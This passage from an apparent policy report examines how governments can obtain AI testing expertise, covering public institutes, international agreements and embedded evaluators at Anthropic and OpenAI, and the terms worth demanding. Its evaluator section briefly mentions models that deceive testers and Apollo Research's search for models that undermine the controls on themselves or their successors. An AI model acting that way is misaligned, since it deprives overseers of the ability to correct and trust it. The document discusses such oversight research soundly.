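Publication also helped, but its timing differed. British operators could read about Huawei's defects while they were still deciding what to buy, whereas the public learned about the 10-second simulator test only after both crashes. A company that can veto or delay an outside report can hold back its findings until after the harm has occurred, even if everything is eventually published.

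Politics may explain part of the difference. Boeing is one of America's biggest exporters, and Congress wanted its aircraft certified quickly. Huawei was a foreign company from a country that British officials already distrusted, so it was easier to criticise. The Huawei arrangement might have worked less well on a British firm. This should worry governments that, like Australia and Singapore, seek investment from AI developers while testing those developers' models.

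#### The number that decides the rule

AI developers' safety frameworks resemble Basel II in that a developer's own tests help decide which safeguards its model needs. A lower capability score saves the developer money, as a lower estimated default rate did for banks. Nobody has shown that AI developers understate their models' capabilities for this reason, and their published risk reports give outsiders more to check than Boeing's designees gave the FAA. But the savings give developers a reason to test less thoroughly, and the German study suggests that such an incentive can distort results even when a supervisor has approved the method.

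A health ministry could guard against this without a large laboratory by asking which assumption justifies lighter checks on its helpline and testing that assumption itself. If the supplier's safety case depends on a nurse answering every flagged call within two minutes, the ministry can time the calls, including those at three in the morning. The contract could also require the supplier to report any result that contradicts such an assumption, even if nobody asks, which the FAA did not require of Boeing when its test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond.

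#### Microsoft's reading of the lessons

Some AI companies have studied these precedents themselves. In December 2024 Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI brought together independent experts from fields including civil aviation and cybersecurity, according to the company's blog post *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. The experts wrote eight case studies on how their fields evaluate and test for risk. In August 2025 Microsoft published a white paper with the same title that draws lessons from the case studies and makes recommendations to policymakers.

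The project is useful, and asking outsiders to write the case studies was a sensible safeguard. But Microsoft chose the fields and wrote the synthesis, and governments may use its recommendations to regulate Microsoft. The company might sincerely conclude from the history of aviation that industry expertise is valuable, while a crash investigator would conclude that the regulator needs adequate staff. Fortunately, Microsoft also published the eight studies separately, so officials can read them before reading the company's synthesis.

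## Where else can governments get this expertise, and on what terms?

Officials can read Microsoft's eight studies without Microsoft's help, but they need a company's consent to examine its unreleased models unless a law gives them access. For much of the rest of what the firms offer, governments can build their own institute, borrow expertise from another country's, or turn to independent evaluators, universities and international bodies.

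### What public capacity costs

Britain's AI Security Institute is the obvious model for a national institute. ABC News puts its budget at about $80 million a year, and Transformer reported that it had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. One year of that budget equals 40% of the $200 million that Sofi reports for Rwanda's whole Digital Acceleration Project.

A health ministry could manage with much less. Five testers on top American federal salaries would cost just under $1 million a year before overheads. They could test each helpline update with the Swahili questions, measure how quickly nurses answer flagged calls, and read the supplier's safety case critically, though they couldn't judge whether a new model would help someone build a weapon.

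A local university might do part of this for less, and may know the language and the medicine better than either the ministry or the supplier. Anyone can test a public model, and academics like to publish their results. They have more trouble getting access to the firms' records. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a programme in which Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers had about 60 days and received only aggregate results, not transcripts. This protected users' privacy, but it meant the researchers couldn't check Anthropic's classifications against what users had written. The samples also left out everyone who uses Claude through a business plan or the programming interface, which is how a ministry's helpline would use it.

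International bodies spread the cost over many countries. The International AI Safety Report, for example, is free to any government, but it relies mostly on published evidence, and its writers couldn't test the developers' internal systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency is better placed than most such bodies because it is testing two American models itself.

### What governments tell each other

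Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on AI safety on 25 May 2026, less than eight weeks after Australia's agreement with Anthropic. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries' institutes aim to share what they know about new capabilities, risks and testing, and to do research together. They will also support the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which Britain's institute shares methods with similar bodies in other major economies. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the two institutes may exchange staff.

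Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so Britain will probably do most of the teaching. A British tester on loan to Australia would have no product to sell and would have tested several developers' models. That experience partly addresses Toby Walsh's complaint that checking Anthropic's models alone isn't enough.

In October Britain renewed a partnership with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on evaluation methods and work on compatible security standards. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This lets them discuss findings too dangerous to publish, but it leaves out countries outside the alliance, such as Singapore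 and Rwanda.

#### How much of it depends on the firms

Governments can share test methods, question sets and results on public models without asking any company, but not findings about unreleased models. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from Britain's institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies".

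Washington had changed its mind by October. But while the request stood, Britain had no early findings on those models to share with Australia, which had no part in the dispute. An agreement between two institutes can't give either of them access that a developer or its government has refused to both.

Sharing can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a British test has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, and Australia, Canada and Singapore all rely on it. Three governments will vouch for the model, but the chance that they are all wrong is still 20%. If each had run its own independent test of the same quality, the chance would be 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). In practice, the chance with three separate tests would fall somewhere in between, because institutes that learn from each other tend to overlook the same things. Common standards make results easier to compare, but they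 also make this problem a little worse.

### The American centre and the White House

Government testing centres don't sell AI models, but they have political superiors. In about April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage the American centre, now called CAISSI: Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to those two men.

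In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was already operating informally. According to the story, which ABC News carried, critics feared that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

Nobody has shown that the White House changed any of the centre's findings, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it did, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. The centre also has no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute is filling in.

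Cairncross's office also asked developers to keep their models from British testers. It later refused to hand over key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office may have had sound security reasons both times, but a foreign ministry that hoped to use American test results would depend on an office that has so far preferred not to share them.

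The Associated Press compared the centre with the American road safety agency, which runs its own crash tests and publishes the data. A carmaker or minister who disliked a result would have to dispute that data. Britain's institute comes closer to this model than the American one, since it has published awkward findings, including an accident in its own testing.

### Evaluators inside the firms

Governments can also get expertise from independent evaluators. The best known, METR, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is close to the British institute's annual budget, though METR may have to make the money last longer than a year.

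METR has usually had to negotiate for access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review confidential evidence for its first report on risks from AI agents inside companies. METR says the companies could approve which confidential evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. These *embedded evaluators* can observe a model during training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same pledge.

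#### Who pays

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, two and a half times the British institute's budget.

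Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it useful experience of how customers use the models but also a reason not to frighten those customers. Huawei also paid for its examiners in Banbury, but a British official signed their findings.

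#### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were privately asking for a good deal of control. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

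This fear has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and tried to reach its internal data in May through an opening it had left by mistake. It believes they got nothing sensitive. But the details a company most wants to protect are often the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk. For instance, a company's training method may be both its main advantage over competitors and the reason its model deceives testers.

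Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over outside evaluators' reports until at least 5 October, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves new evaluators' reports until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has cut a lot.

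#### Anthropic and METR

On 15 October six METR employees got desks at Anthropic, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto publication, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have weaker rights to publish.

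Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. That is a good rule, but the arrangement with Accenture doesn't fit it well.

A month earlier, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the people it examines. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its building also hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up the audit. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has.

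METR's reviews of Anthropic have been fairly harsh, which weakens the complaint that the two are too close. The complaint about METR's lack of authority is harder to answer, because the law requires banks to let their supervisors in, while Anthropic has only promised to do the same for METR.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

A month after METR started working inside Anthropic, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, secure workspaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

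Apollo Research planned to have six staff spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They would ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

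Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible groups, but saw no employee-level access.

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", as Faisal reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to reach a firm conclusion on either the models or the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

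The public learned of the dispute less than three weeks after the announcement. Apollo Research had insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, an evaluator that sees very little and finds nothing wrong can appear to endorse a reassurance it doesn't believe.

Delaying publication can do similar damage. Suppose an evaluator finds a fault in a model in March, and the company asks it to delay the report by 90 days. A ministry that buys the model in April does so without seeing the findings. By the time the report appears in June, the company may have replaced the model and can say, perhaps truthfully, that it has fixed the fault.

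Governments can read the embedded evaluators' published work for free, but it probably won't cover a helpline. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

### Terms worth asking for

A government that accepts help from a firm can borrow terms from agreements that already exist, although several of the examples are partial.

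| Term | Problem it addresses | Cost | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the agreement and the findings | Hidden favours; selective evidence | Security checks; some risk to trade secrets | Australia and Anthropic (the text); Anthropic and METR (findings, with redactions) |
| Keep safety advice apart from procurement | The adviser shapes the tender | Separate teams, which a small ministry may not have | UK and Google DeepMind, as a stated intention |
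| Work with several suppliers | One firm's habits become the standard | Repeated tests and connections | The US centre's agreements with five developers |
| Keep findings in public hands | The firm buries a bad result | Secure storage, and staff who can read the results | OpenAI's offer to oversight bodies |
| Fix prices and exit terms | Price rises and sudden endings | Probably a smaller discount | OpenAI and GSA, until the end of 2028; later prices not stated |
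| Limit moves between the two sides | Testers go easy on a future employer | Harder recruitment | OpenAI's cool-off periods for embedded assessors |
| Evaluate after a fixed time | Attendance passes for success | An outside evaluator, and measurements before the start | Rwanda's education pilot, though the partners report on themselves |

A right to publish does little good if the firm can redact anything it calls confidential. The government could ask to see the full text, have a third party settle disputes over redactions, and cap publication delays at, say, 30 days unless publishing would expose an unrepaired flaw.

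Exit terms need similar care. A ministry might ask for six months' notice before a service ends and for its records in a format that another supplier can read. No company can guarantee that notice, because its own government could order it to stop the service the same evening, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. The contract could still require the supplier to help move the helpline to a replacement.

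Limits on staff moves protect both sides, but they are the term most likely to hurt the government, because fewer good people will take a testing job if they may not join an AI developer for a year after leaving the ministry. The ministry could pay former testers half their salary for that year. In a team of five on equal pay, with one leaving each year, that would add 10% to the salary bill. Barring former testers only from work on the ministry's own contracts would be cheaper, but a tester hoping for a job at the supplier would still have a reason to favour it.

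### Would firms walk away?

A firm that finds the terms too strict can take its engineers, credits and early warnings elsewhere. Small countries have the most reason to worry about this. Singapore has more to bargain with than Rwanda does, including a respected institute and a stake in Anthropic, but it still doesn't see the company's models before release.

How risky it is to ask depends on the term. Anthropic has already accepted a published text and a clause against favouritism in Australia, and Google DeepMind accepted similar terms in Britain, so another government could ask for both with little risk. Firms give up more when they guarantee prices or grant the right to publish findings. Anthropic reportedly sought strict control at first, but within ten days it gave METR the right to publish. But it had promised that right in public, and the press was asking about it. A health ministry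 negotiating quietly wouldn't have the same leverage.

Governments could instead require access by law. Duball reports that the White House pact of September 2026 did not do this and that the administration announced no means of enforcing the pact. President Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", but about two weeks later METR's six evaluators had desks at Anthropic.

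The European Union's legal powers directly address the weakness that Gyges sees in METR's position, because a developer can't withdraw access that the law requires. A law can make a company hand over documents and a model, but it is less effective at getting help that depends on goodwill, such as an engineer volunteering that a test is badly designed. It also doesn't resolve conflicts between governments. If the EU demanded a model that the United States had barred foreigners from using, the developer would have to break one law or the other.

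A ministry has some power without any new law, because it is a customer. In the tender for its helpline, it could require every bidder to accept tests in Swahili by an evaluator the ministry chooses, and publication of the results, good or bad. A firm that refused would not get the contract, and the ministry would learn something about the firm before sending it any patients' questions.
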